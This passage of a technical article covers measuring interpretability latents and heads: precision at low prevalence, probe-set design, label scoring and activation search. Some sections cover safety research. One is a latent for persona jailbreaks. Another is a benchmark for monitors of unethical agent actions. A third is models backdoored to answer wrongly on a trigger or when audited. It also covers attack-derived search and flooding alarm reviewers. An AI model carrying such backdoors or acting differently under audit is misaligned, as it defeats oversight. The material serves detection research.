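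Another latent in the same SAE showed a similar split. On web pages it fired on descriptions of someone's sarcasm, such as one in a report on a football coach's interview, and in chats it fired on instructions to write sarcastically.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related pairs in open models. One latent in Gemma 3 27B fired on attempts to switch the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Strengthening it made 62% of the model's replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Of a million web documents, the ones that most strongly activated latents like this one were stories about villains and domination. The match across four models makes it less likely that the toxic persona is a quirk of GPT-4o.

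Fine-tuning models on those web documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning on instructions and replies that a language model had written from the same content did. This is good evidence that conversational text affects a model differently from web text on the same subject, though the change in wording may also have contributed.

Both readings of the toxic persona latent consist of its strongest examples, so they don't give a firing rate. A company deciding whether to use the latent as an alarm would still have to count how often it fires.

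### Precision when the concept is rare

The toxic persona latent's score of 0.96 at separating persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts doesn't depend on how common jailbreaks are, so it can't show what share of alarms would be false. If the latent's activations followed two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of prompt, a score of 0.96 would allow a hit rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of about 12%. At those rates, if one prompt in 100 were a persona jailbreak, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The harmless prompts in that test also came from a collection of instructions, not from live traffic, so they may have included few villains' monologues.

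*PreAct-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem for monitors that are language models rather than latents. It contains 1,000 paired sequences of actions by an AI agent, half ethical and half leading up to an unethical act. The monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the sequence ends. The paper also estimates precision at a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of real user queries that earlier studies found to be malicious. In its example, a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Among 100 queries, it flags about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct.

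The adjustment changed which monitors looked best. Gemma3-27B had the highest average score on the balanced test, 0.839 on a measure that combines precision and hit rate. The comparison leaves out GPT-5-mini, which had written the sequences. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical sequences, but its precision at 8% prevalence was 35%, which implies that it also flagged about 14% of the ethical ones. GPT-5.4 scored lower on the balanced test, at 0.815, and missed 31% of the unethical sequences, but all its flags were correct.

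Even that perfect precision depends on the assumed prevalence. If a monitor makes no false alarms on 1,000 ethical sequences, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A rate that high hardly matters at a prevalence of 8%, but if only one sequence in 10,000 were unethical, precision could be as low as 2%. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that its 8% is a stand-in, since the share of users who make malicious requests differs from the share of occasions on which an agent misbehaves. The second share is probably much lower.

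Researchers often choose a threshold on a balanced test set, which makes the problem worse. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two thresholds for one latent.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Correct decisions on a balanced set | 90% | 80% |
| Precision at 8% prevalence | 44% | 91% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 0.9% | 11% |
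| Alarms per million conversations at 0.1% prevalence | 100,800 | 5,595 |

The low threshold is clearly better on the balanced set. On traffic where one conversation in 1,000 contains the concept, however, it produces 100,800 alarms per million conversations, of which only 900 are correct, so the reviewers would soon stop reading them.

The best threshold can be calculated if the company knows the costs of its mistakes. Let π be the prevalence, and let L be the likelihood ratio at one exact activation strength, meaning how much more common that strength is in conversations with the concept than in those without it. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when

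L > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 on a balanced set, 11.5 at 8% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%. A threshold tuned on balanced data is therefore far too low for rare concepts, unless a miss is about as bad as 999 false alarms, as it might be for a conversation about building a weapon. Then the low threshold is right in principle, but the company has to find a cheaper way to check 100,800 alarms, such as having a language model read them first. When nobody can agree on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, a company can raise the threshold until its reviewers can read all the daily alarms.

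### Where traffic falls short

Users' conversations are private, so usually only the developer, or a company running the model for its own customers, can measure precision on them, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Developers could at least let outsiders check the arithmetic by publishing the counts behind a precision figure, without the conversations.

Most published work uses public chats instead. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, supplied the chat text for the refusal experiments of 2024, for OpenAI's published examples in 2025 and for Galichin and colleagues in 2026. It is a reasonable source of realistic requests, but its replies come from many models. Placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names, so a latent for personal names would have few names to fire on. The dataset also predates the long tool-using sessions of recent agents. A precision measured on it is an estimate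 for the people who used those models at that time, who will differ from the users of any current product.

Live traffic data goes out of date too, though more slowly if the company keeps sampling. Once users learn that certain requests trigger a review, some will deliberately reword them, and the latent's hit rate may fall. Precision among the remaining firings could stay the same, so a company that judged only firings would not notice the drop.

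The most serious gap in deployment traffic is that it may contain no examples of the events a company fears most. If nobody among a million independent users has tried to get help with a weapon, the sample can establish only that the rate of such attempts is probably below three per million users. The hit rate can't be calculated without any attempts, so the traffic can't distinguish a latent that would catch every attempt from one that would catch none. Testing whether the latent would fire on such a request requires writing one. Past traffic is also a weak basis for predicting deliberate acts, because one determined group can quickly raise their prevalence.

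## Measuring a component on curated probe sets

The simplest argument for a curated probe set is that the researcher decides how often the concept occurs, so a concept that turns up once in a billion texts can still make up half the set. For example, a company whose traffic contains no requests for help with a weapon can write 200 of them and run the model on each. If the latent fires on 180, its hit rate on those requests is 90%, which the company could not have measured from its traffic.

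The other argument concerns concepts that always appear together in the corpus, like medical advice and the phrase "consult your doctor" in the earlier example. A researcher can write texts with the combinations that the corpus lacks. Suppose they write 200 texts of each of four kinds and record how often the latent fires (the numbers here are invented).

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
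|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 94% | 91% |
| No medical advice | 3% | 0% |

The latent responds to the advice and hardly at all to the phrase. A latent for the phrase would have had high rates throughout the left-hand column and low rates in the right. The comparison takes only 800 short texts, but all four rates were measured on made-up texts, written in whatever style came naturally to the writer.

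### Building the set

The positives for the "phishing" latent should be phishing messages with as little else in common as possible, such as a fake bank alert, a fake parcel notice, a note from a supposed IT department, an attempt in Spanish and one full of spelling mistakes. If every positive contains the word "password", a latent that responds only to that word will get a hit rate of 100%.

Language models can easily write positive examples, but how varied the examples are depends on the prompt. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for sentences containing the words of the label and tells the model to take the label literally, without generalising. Sentences written this way can't be used to distinguish a latent that responds to a concept from one that responds to the words usually used for it.

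The negatives should share surface features with the positives. For phishing, that means real bank notices asking customers to log in, security training material, and messages from users who want to know whether an email is real. The most informative negatives are minimal edits of positives, such as a fake bank alert with its link changed to the bank's own site. If the latent fires equally on both versions, it is not detecting the deception.

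Some texts are hard to classify, such as a news article that quotes a phishing email in full. The researcher should write down a rule for these cases before looking at any activations. Otherwise it is tempting to move the article to the positives after seeing the latent fire on it, which raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate.

The probe set should also include a few thousand ordinary texts drawn at random from chats, code and web pages. They can show that the latent fires on things the researcher never thought of. Someone has to read the texts that activate the latent, because a few may contain real phishing.

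Finally, the researcher sets part of the collection aside before choosing a threshold or adjusting the label, and uses that part once, at the end. The split should follow how the texts were made. If 500 positives came from ten templates, a random split puts texts from all ten in both halves, so testing on the held-out half merely repeats the first result. Holding out three whole templates is a better test. It also shows that the evidence is closer to ten examples than 500.

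### The negatives decide the false-alarm rate

In a made-up example, the phishing latent fires on 0.1% of ordinary chats, 2% of code and 30% of near-miss texts such as genuine bank notices. None of these texts contains phishing, so every firing is a false alarm. A probe set with equal numbers of each kind gives a false-alarm rate of 10.7%. The rate on the company's traffic would be lower because it contains very few near misses.

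| Kind of text | Firing rate | Share of an equal mix | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.1% | one third | 79% |
| Code | 2% | one third | 20% |
| Near misses | 30% | one third | 1% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | **10.7%** | **0.78%** |

With a hit rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio is about 8 on the probe set and about 115 on traffic. Dropping the near misses from the probe set would have made the latent look even better. A single false-alarm rate from a curated set is therefore of little use unless the researcher also reports what the negatives were.

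As with prose and code, the remedy is to report each group separately, then weight its firing rate by its share of the concept-free texts in the population that matters. The same weighting works for the hit rate, with kinds of phishing as the groups. This weighting depends on two conditions that are hard to meet.

One assumption is that the weights, meaning each group's share of traffic, are known. The company can estimate them by sorting a random sample of its traffic, but the estimate for the smallest group will have the largest error relative to its size. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, ten near misses would suggest a share of 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. Across that range, the false-alarm rate runs from 0.60% to 0.96%. If phishing became a news story and near misses rose to 3% of traffic, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.4%.

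The other condition is that each group in the probe set resembles the same group in traffic. Near misses that a researcher wrote to trigger false alarms are probably harder than the ones users send. If users' near misses activate the latent only 10% of the time, the true rate is 0.58%. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the set. Suppose legal documents make up 5% of traffic and the latent fires on 20% of them, but the set contains none. Those documents alone would add one percentage point to the false-alarm rate, more than everything in the table combined.

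Group sizes matter too. With 300 texts per group, the researcher would most likely see no firings on ordinary chat and could conclude only that the rate is below about 1%. Since chat makes up 79% of traffic, that uncertainty is as large as the whole 0.78%. The near misses need far fewer texts than their 30% might suggest, because their weight is so small. A set for estimating a rate on traffic should contain thousands of ordinary texts and a few hundred near misses. A set for telling phishing from bank notices can leave out the ordinary texts.

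### Automated scores for labels

Most probe sets that researchers use today mix texts that activate the component with texts that don't, and no person has read them. A language model tests a label by sorting these texts, and the label's score is the share it sorts correctly.

The texts that don't activate a latent are usually a random sample of the corpus, which makes the test much easier for some wrong labels to pass than for others. For example, a latent might fire on every text about tennis and nothing else, and a judge might see 50 texts that activated it and 50 that did not.

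| Label | Silent texts drawn at random | Silent texts about other sports |
|---|---|---|
| "Tennis" | 100% | 100% |
| "Sport" | 99% | 50% |

If one of the 50 random texts is about sport, a judge using the label "sport" makes one mistake. If all 50 are about other sports, the judge answers yes every time and does no better than guessing. Random texts catch an overly broad label when it describes something common. For example, a judge using the label "sentences containing a verb" would score about 50% on either mix. Random texts miss overly broad labels for rare things, and latents usually respond to rare things.

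He and colleagues scored the same labels in several ways. One set of labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and another from a language model they had trained to write labels. The first two tests below used 300 latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In the third, three people judged labels for 50 latents.

| Test | Neuronpedia's labels | He and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|
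| Five sentences written from the label activate the latent more, on average, than five unrelated sentences (share of labels) | 63% | 77% |
| A sentence written from the label reaches half the latent's highest recorded activation (share of sentences) | 21% | 46% |
| A person with the label picks the activating text over a similar silent one (share of choices, chance 50%) | 62% | 87% |

The first test is lenient because the instructions for writing it require negatives unrelated to the label. A latent normally doesn't fire on those, so it can pass by firing weakly on just one of the five positives. The second test has no negatives. Only the third includes near misses, and on that test people using Neuronpedia's labels did only slightly better than chance.

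Two of their examples show what goes wrong with labels. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML buttons written from that label did not activate it. The new label named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from it reached an activation of 136, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 81. The old label was therefore too broad. For another latent, GPT-5 had proposed third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs did not activate the latent, but a list of invented film titles containing "Hates" activated it strongly. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label did fit the examples behind it.

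Labels can also be too narrow, and tests that generate sentences from the label often miss this. If a latent fires on all Dart code but its label mentions only one Dart library, every sentence about that library will activate the latent and the label will score perfectly. He and colleagues trained their model to prefer labels whose sentences activated the latent most, which favors narrow labels. When the model chose among ten candidate labels instead of two, its sentences activated the latents more reliably, but the labels matched the latents' effects on model output less well. They describe this as a trade-off between strong activation and breadth of meaning.

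*DECODE* is about finding out why a label fails. Its scoring follows the usual pattern, with random silent texts and 0.5 as chance, and adds two variants. In one, the judge has to tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones. In the other, a program compares the meaning of the label with the meaning of each text, without a judge. Three interpretability researchers then used the system to sort 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B into five categories:

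- the label fits
- the label misses a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending
- the label misses a shared topic or tone
- the latent fires on texts with nothing in common
- two latents divide one concept between them at an arbitrary boundary

Each researcher sorted about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their choices to the rest. The three sets of results classed 45% to 51% of the labels as fitting and 43% to 46% of the latents as firing on nothing coherent. In the same paper, a rule that sorted by scores alone identified only 10% of the incoherent latents and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the researchers' sessions identified 67% to 87%.

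The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scores, because the rule passed any label averaging at least 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that guessing earns. One author judged the 233 latents in the answer key, with help from a language model. The classifier also reproduced the researchers' choices poorly, so the shares for all 16,384 latents are rough. Still, a passing score is clearly weak evidence of a coherent latent.

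The last category on the list matters most for hit rates. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". The first latent's label would have seemed accurate to anyone who read only the text it fired on. Testing it on a probe set of words beginning with "sta" would have shown that it missed "state". One of the three researchers asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the latent fired.

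### Screening many latents on one set

Testing every latent on a labelled probe set and keeping those that respond can produce many false detectors. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, about 1,600 would pass at the usual 5% significance level even if none had anything to do with the concept.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M carried information about sentiment, using a correction to limit false discoveries. The probe set was 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. For every latent, Enkhbayar generated an artificial twin that had the same correlations with the other latents but no information about sentiment, then trained one classifier on the originals and twins together. A latent counted as a discovery only if the classifier relied on it more than on its twin,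 by a margin chosen so that about 10% of the discoveries would be false. 129 latents passed.

Enkhbayar calls the other 383 latents noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far, because a good latent for actors' names would fail a test about sentiment. The correction also guards only against coincidence. If negative reviews in the set tended to be longer, a latent that tracks length could pass. The 10% guarantee treats activations as roughly bell-shaped, which is a poor fit for latents that are mostly zero, and the only accuracy reported, 77.4%, is on the sentences used for training. A second probe set by a different author would be an easy check on all of these problems.

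### What a single template can hide

Some probe sets consist of one sentence pattern with interchangeable parts. The indirect object task is the best-known example in interpretability. A model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers can swap the names, places and objects, and the answer is a single token. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because it supplies both successes and failures. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the behaviour to a few groups of attention heads. Some find the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

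Researchers thought the model tracked names by their positions. According to *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, it instead tracks whether a name comes before or after the word "and". In the template's "John and Mary", the first name always comes before "and", so these prompts fit both explanations equally well. Telling the explanations apart requires a sentence that breaks the pattern, such as one where John goes to the store with Mary.

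Averages over a template can also mislead. The task has two versions, called ABBA and BABA after the order of the names, where A is the right answer. An ABBA prompt has the form "Mary and John ... John ... Mary", and a BABA prompt starts with "John and Mary" instead. Tan (2024), in *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a latent in an attention layer's output that seemed important to the task when he and a colleague measured its effect over all the prompts. Its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA prompts. If removing a latent lowers the score by two points on half the prompts and has no effect on the other half, the average drop is one point, and a researcher who reports the average will conclude that the latent matters for the task in general.

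Tan suggests reporting the spread of the effect along with its average, and directly checking suspected causes such as name order. He warns that trying one split after another until the results look tidy creates the same problem as screening thousands of latents. He thought the wider circuit would probably hold up under these checks, though he had not tested it rigorously.

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10) is one of a few heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* found to push the model's predictions away from the correct name. The paper called them negative name movers and speculated that they helped the model hedge its predictions. It seemed odd that training would produce a part that made the model worse at its task.

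*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's pretraining data, and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the probability of repeating it. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the indirect object task, the word to copy is always the right answer, so a head that discourages copying always looks harmful. On web text, copying is often a mistake, and the head reduces the model's overall prediction error.

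Their evidence came from several kinds of input:

- They sampled from the 5% of web-text predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of the benefit it brings. In 80% of the sampled cases, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten it suppressed most.
- They stripped the head of everything except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, across the whole corpus. The stripped head preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.
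- They read the head's weights directly, without any corpus. For 84.7% of the words and word pieces in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to an item puts that same item among the ten that the head suppresses most.
- They ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. Of all GPT-2 small's heads, 10.7 was the strongest at suppressing the repeats, as it was at suppressing names in the indirect object task.

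The 80% figure is the weakest of these because the sample included only places where the head helped, so the indirect object task could hardly have contributed. The 76.9% covers both helpful and harmful cases. It equals 1 − D₁/D₀, where D₀ is how far the model's predictions move on average when the head's direct effect is removed, and D₁ is how far they move when only copy suppression is kept. Nearly a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the researchers could not say exactly when or how strongly the head would act. The old guess about hedging had some support, since removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, but the researchers caution that this may be a by-product.

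Later work supports the new description. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* did not target this head in particular, but found latents that suppress the prediction of an earlier token. Head 10.7 may be an unusually easy case, though, because it has one main role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates, from a qualitative look at every head in GPT-2 small, that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. A single template would show at most some of such a head's roles.

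The first label is also still in use. A GPT-5 answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists head 10.7 as a negative name mover that suppresses the subject, which is John in the example above. That description is wrong even for the template, where the head suppresses Mary.

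## Searching for inputs that activate a component

Activation search uses an algorithm to build inputs, so it can produce ones that appear in neither curated probe sets nor corpora, which are limited to texts people have written.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) searched a corpus for the five-word passages that most activated one neuron in a language model, and found only passages about horse racing. From these results alone, a researcher would have labelled the neuron "horse racing", but a passage built by optimisation to activate the same neuron also contained words from motorbike racing.

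Any corpus leaves out most possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Some latents may not fire at all in a given sample, which leaves a labeller with no examples of them. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a public set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, treats it as satisfactory if about 10% of the latents never fire in 100,000 tokens.

Search is also the natural way to test a universal label, such as "this latent never fires unless the text mentions a bridge". One counterexample refutes such a label, and a random sample is likely to miss counterexamples that are rare.

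Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, give four reasons for preferring search to reading a corpus's strongest examples:

- The corpus that researchers read is usually smaller than the model's training data, so it has fewer examples for each latent.
- If two things always occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language people discuss it in, the corpus can't show which one the latent responds to.
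- Search can pursue other goals, such as making two latents fire at once. For one latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet", after the hero Tony Stark.
- Search constructs inputs that cause the latent to fire, while corpus methods find correlations and can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

The second reason is the most useful for labelling, since it concerns the "consult your doctor" problem and the researcher doesn't have to guess which combinations to write. The fourth is overstated, because a corpus text that activates a latent causes it to fire just as a constructed one does. In both cases, the researcher still has to find out which part of the text was responsible.

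Search also takes a lot of compute. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, a run for one latent took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, searching for inputs for every latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents would take about 15 days, whereas a single pass over a corpus records every latent at once. Search therefore makes most sense for the few latents that a conclusion depends on.

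### How the search changes a text

In an image network, an algorithm can raise a neuron's activation by adjusting each pixel a little. Tokens can't be adjusted a little, so the algorithm has to replace one whole token with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that researchers first developed for attacking chat models, does this in four steps:

1. It starts from some text, often a string of random tokens.
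2. For every position, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the activation.
3. It draws a batch of replacements from those with the best estimates and runs the model on each resulting text.
4. It keeps the text with the highest activation and repeats the process.

The estimates only weakly predict which replacements will raise the activation. When Cardoso and colleagues tested the replacements, those that raised it were spread almost evenly across the estimated ranking, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top.

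The text that comes out is usually gibberish, mixing languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text *t* with a high value of

score(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) × Σ log p_i.

Here f(t) is the component's activation on the text, n is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability the language model assigns to the i-th token given the earlier tokens. The average of −log p_i is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. A cross-entropy of 3 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 20, and a cross-entropy of 9 means about 1 in 8,000. The number λ sets how much activation the algorithm gives up for more natural text.

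In an invented example, a normal sentence activates a latent at 40 and has a cross-entropy of 4, while a garbled string activates it at 60 and has a cross-entropy of 9. With λ = 2, the sentence scores 40 − 2 × 4 = 32 and the string scores 60 − 2 × 9 = 42. With λ = 5, the sentence scores higher, 20 to 15. EPO uses several values of λ at once and keeps the best text for each, which gives the researcher a range from fluent texts with moderate activations to strange ones with very high activations.

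### Search against the strongest corpus examples

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search on 205 latents from public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the latents by hand to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. As a baseline, they used the training corpus examples that activate each latent most strongly, as listed on Neuronpedia.

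They compared EPO with two variants of their own. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to suggest new versions of the current texts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and has another language model rewrite the words around them. They also tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which has no fluency penalty, and GPT-4o alone, which they gave Neuronpedia's label and strongest examples for the latent and asked to write a text that activated it. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing.

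| Method | Share of latents on which it beat the strongest corpus example |
|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o with the label and examples | 17.3% |

It isn't very surprising when a search finds an input that activates a component more strongly than any text in a corpus, because the search optimises activation directly. The higher activation also doesn't mean that the component's label is wrong. For example, a search on a latent correctly labelled "bridges" might produce a text that mentions bridges many times.

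The results for individual latents are more informative. The corpus examples for one latent were mostly about recent celebrities, but the search got stronger activations by mentioning famous people from the past, so "famous people" would be a better label than "recent celebrities". Another latent fired mostly on the number 1, but Neuronpedia's description of it was misleading. GPT-4o wrote texts from that description, and they activated the latent weakly, while the search used only activations and found the number. Graham and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how many of the 205 labels the search would change, so 95% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

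They also left out latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001% (one in 100,000). The average latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE fired less often than that lower limit. The test therefore excluded the latents with the fewest examples in a corpus, where search should help most but may also be hardest to start.

### Search also misses things

Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, starts by growing several groups of texts one token at a time, then improves them with gradient-guided replacements. It keeps the groups apart so that they don't converge on versions of the same text. They tested it on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of the latents and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%.

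Greedy Coordinate Gradient also beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents, although EPO beat it on 92.4% in *ContextBench*. Differences in scoring explain much of this reversal. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations however strange the text was, while Graham and colleagues discarded texts outside the fluency range, including most of what Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced. Cardoso and colleagues also gave Greedy Coordinate Gradient six independent starting texts, while EPO tended to search variations of a single text.

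The starting text affects the result because the search gets stuck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient three times from the same starting text, the best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the latent's highest corpus activation. Model-written text was a better starting point than random tokens in 62% of cases. A latent that responds to only one token is especially hard to activate, since its activation may not rise until that token is among the candidates.

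Graham and colleagues showed the same weakness in a test where they knew the right answer. They trained three copies of a small Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then searched for the phrase by looking for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token phrase in 5.1% of attempts, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient did so in 2.5%. With about 50 attempts per method, 5.1% is only two or three successes, too few to show a real difference between the methods. Neither recovered any phrase of two or three tokens. If the model behaves normally until the whole phrase is present, a partly correct phrase doesn't make wrong answers more likely, so the search gets no guidance toward the rest. It would then have to find the whole phrase by chance, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

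This search targeted the model's output, not a component, and the choice of target made a large difference in a test on another model. That model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO found no such logs when it optimized for the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect the trigger and used EPO to increase the classifier's output instead. The resulting texts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the trigger is.

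If a search for bridge-free texts that activate a "bridges" latent finds nothing, that is only weak evidence for the label, because the search could have missed an obvious error. The evidence is a little stronger if the same algorithm, with the same budget, can find counterexamples to labels that the researcher knows are wrong. Even then, the failed search doesn't put an upper bound on how often the latent fires on bridge-free text. The 3/n bound for zero firings applies only to inputs drawn at random from the distribution in question, and texts built by an algorithm aren't random draws from user messages or web pages.

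### Existence is not frequency

A successful search shows that an activating text exists, but not how often such texts occur. If 900 of 1,000 searches end in a firing, 90% is the search algorithm's success rate, not the component's base rate. Precision measured on the found texts also depends on the search, because the starting points and the penalty affect what share of those texts fit the label.

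The fluency penalty makes the texts look more like real ones, but it doesn't measure how often the latent fires. The firing rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that activate the latent, and a search finds only a few of them. Any particular text is rare, even a fluent one. A ten-token text with a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, under the language model. It could be one of trillions of texts that activate the latent, or the only one.

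Image researchers came part of the way from searching to sampling. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes a method that repeatedly changes an image in three ways: towards a stronger response from the chosen neuron, towards more probable images, and at random. The random part keeps the process from settling on a single best image, so it wanders among plausible images that activate the neuron. By Bayes' rule,

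log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y),

where x is an image and y is the event that the neuron responds. The method follows the slope of the right-hand side as x changes. The last term, which contains the overall rate of the event, is the same for every image, so its slope is zero and the method never needs to know it. A researcher who uses this method can learn what typical activating images look like, but not how common they are.

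### Does a strange input count against a label?

A search might find that a latent labeled "bridges" fires on a string of punctuation and word fragments that no user would type. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the label.

Graham and colleagues prefer fluent texts, which they consider more likely to occur in deployment and more revealing of how the model works. Work on adversarial inputs suggests why a strange text might be misleading. In superposition, concepts share a limited space, so their directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading along the direction v_j of concept *j* as

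reading = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where a_j is how active concept *j* is, and the sum runs over all the other concepts, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with v_j. In ordinary text few concepts are active at once, so the sum stays small. In an invented case, the bridge direction overlaps by 0.1 with 30 others, and the latent fires at a reading of 4. An ordinary text that activates three of the 30 at strength 5 adds only 1.5 to the reading. A crafted text that activates all 30 adds 15, and the latent fires although the text has nothing to do with bridges.

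Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on small artificial networks, where they could calculate the most effective attack in advance. An algorithm found attacks that closely matched the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They found the same pattern in image classifiers but did not study language models or SAE latents, so it is unclear how many strange activating texts work this way.

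Cardoso and colleagues see little need for the fluency penalty. On 50 latents, chosen to include many difficult ones, larger penalties led to lower activations. Three people also rated texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples), and the penalty didn't noticeably improve the ratings. Texts without a penalty were overwhelmingly interpretable when their activations exceeded the corpus maximum. A string can be gibberish as a sentence and still clearly contain the word or topic that the latent responds to.

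But their raters saw a description of the latent and its strongest corpus examples next to each text, and the top rating required a match with those examples. The test therefore shows that strange texts often contain a pattern already known from the corpus. It gives much weaker evidence about texts that contradict the label, which are the ones in dispute. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and people's ratings of fluency, but a fluent text doesn't necessarily make the latent's pattern clearer.

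Stating the claim being tested resolves most of the disagreement. A string that makes the latent fire without a bridge refutes "never fires without a bridge", but it doesn't change the latent's precision on traffic unless someone types it. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare inputs can appear in deployment, because an attacker can deliberately make them common and because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it did in training. If the latent is used as an alarm that sends conversations to reviewers, an attacker with such a string can flood them with false alarms.

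If the claim is about what the latent represents, the researcher can delete the string's tokens one at a time to find the ones that matter, then put those into ordinary sentences. If the latent still fires, the string has revealed an error in the label that also affects normal text, much as the search did with the number 1. If it fires only on the complete string, interference is a more likely explanation, and the label can stand with a note about the exception.

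### Importance sampling: from found inputs back to rates

A search result can contribute to a firing rate if the researcher knows how likely the algorithm was to produce each text and how likely that text is in the distribution of interest. Importance sampling uses the ratio of the two. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the distribution of interest, and q(x) its probability in a second distribution that the researcher has designed to contain many activating texts. Then

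firing rate = average over texts drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the component fires on x, otherwise 0].

The ratio corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a latent fires only when a text ends in "Golden Gate", and tokens in the distribution of interest are independent. If "Golden" and "Gate" each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the latent's firing rate is 1 in 100 million. The researcher designs q to put "Golden" in the second-last position half the time and, independently, "Gate" in the last position half the time, without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. The latent then fires on a quarter of the samples. Each firing gets a weight of (0.0001/0.5)², or 4 in 100 million, so the estimated rate is a quarter of that, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100 million. A sample of 1,000 texts estimates the rate to within about 11%. Direct sampling would need 25 billion texts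 to collect as many firings.

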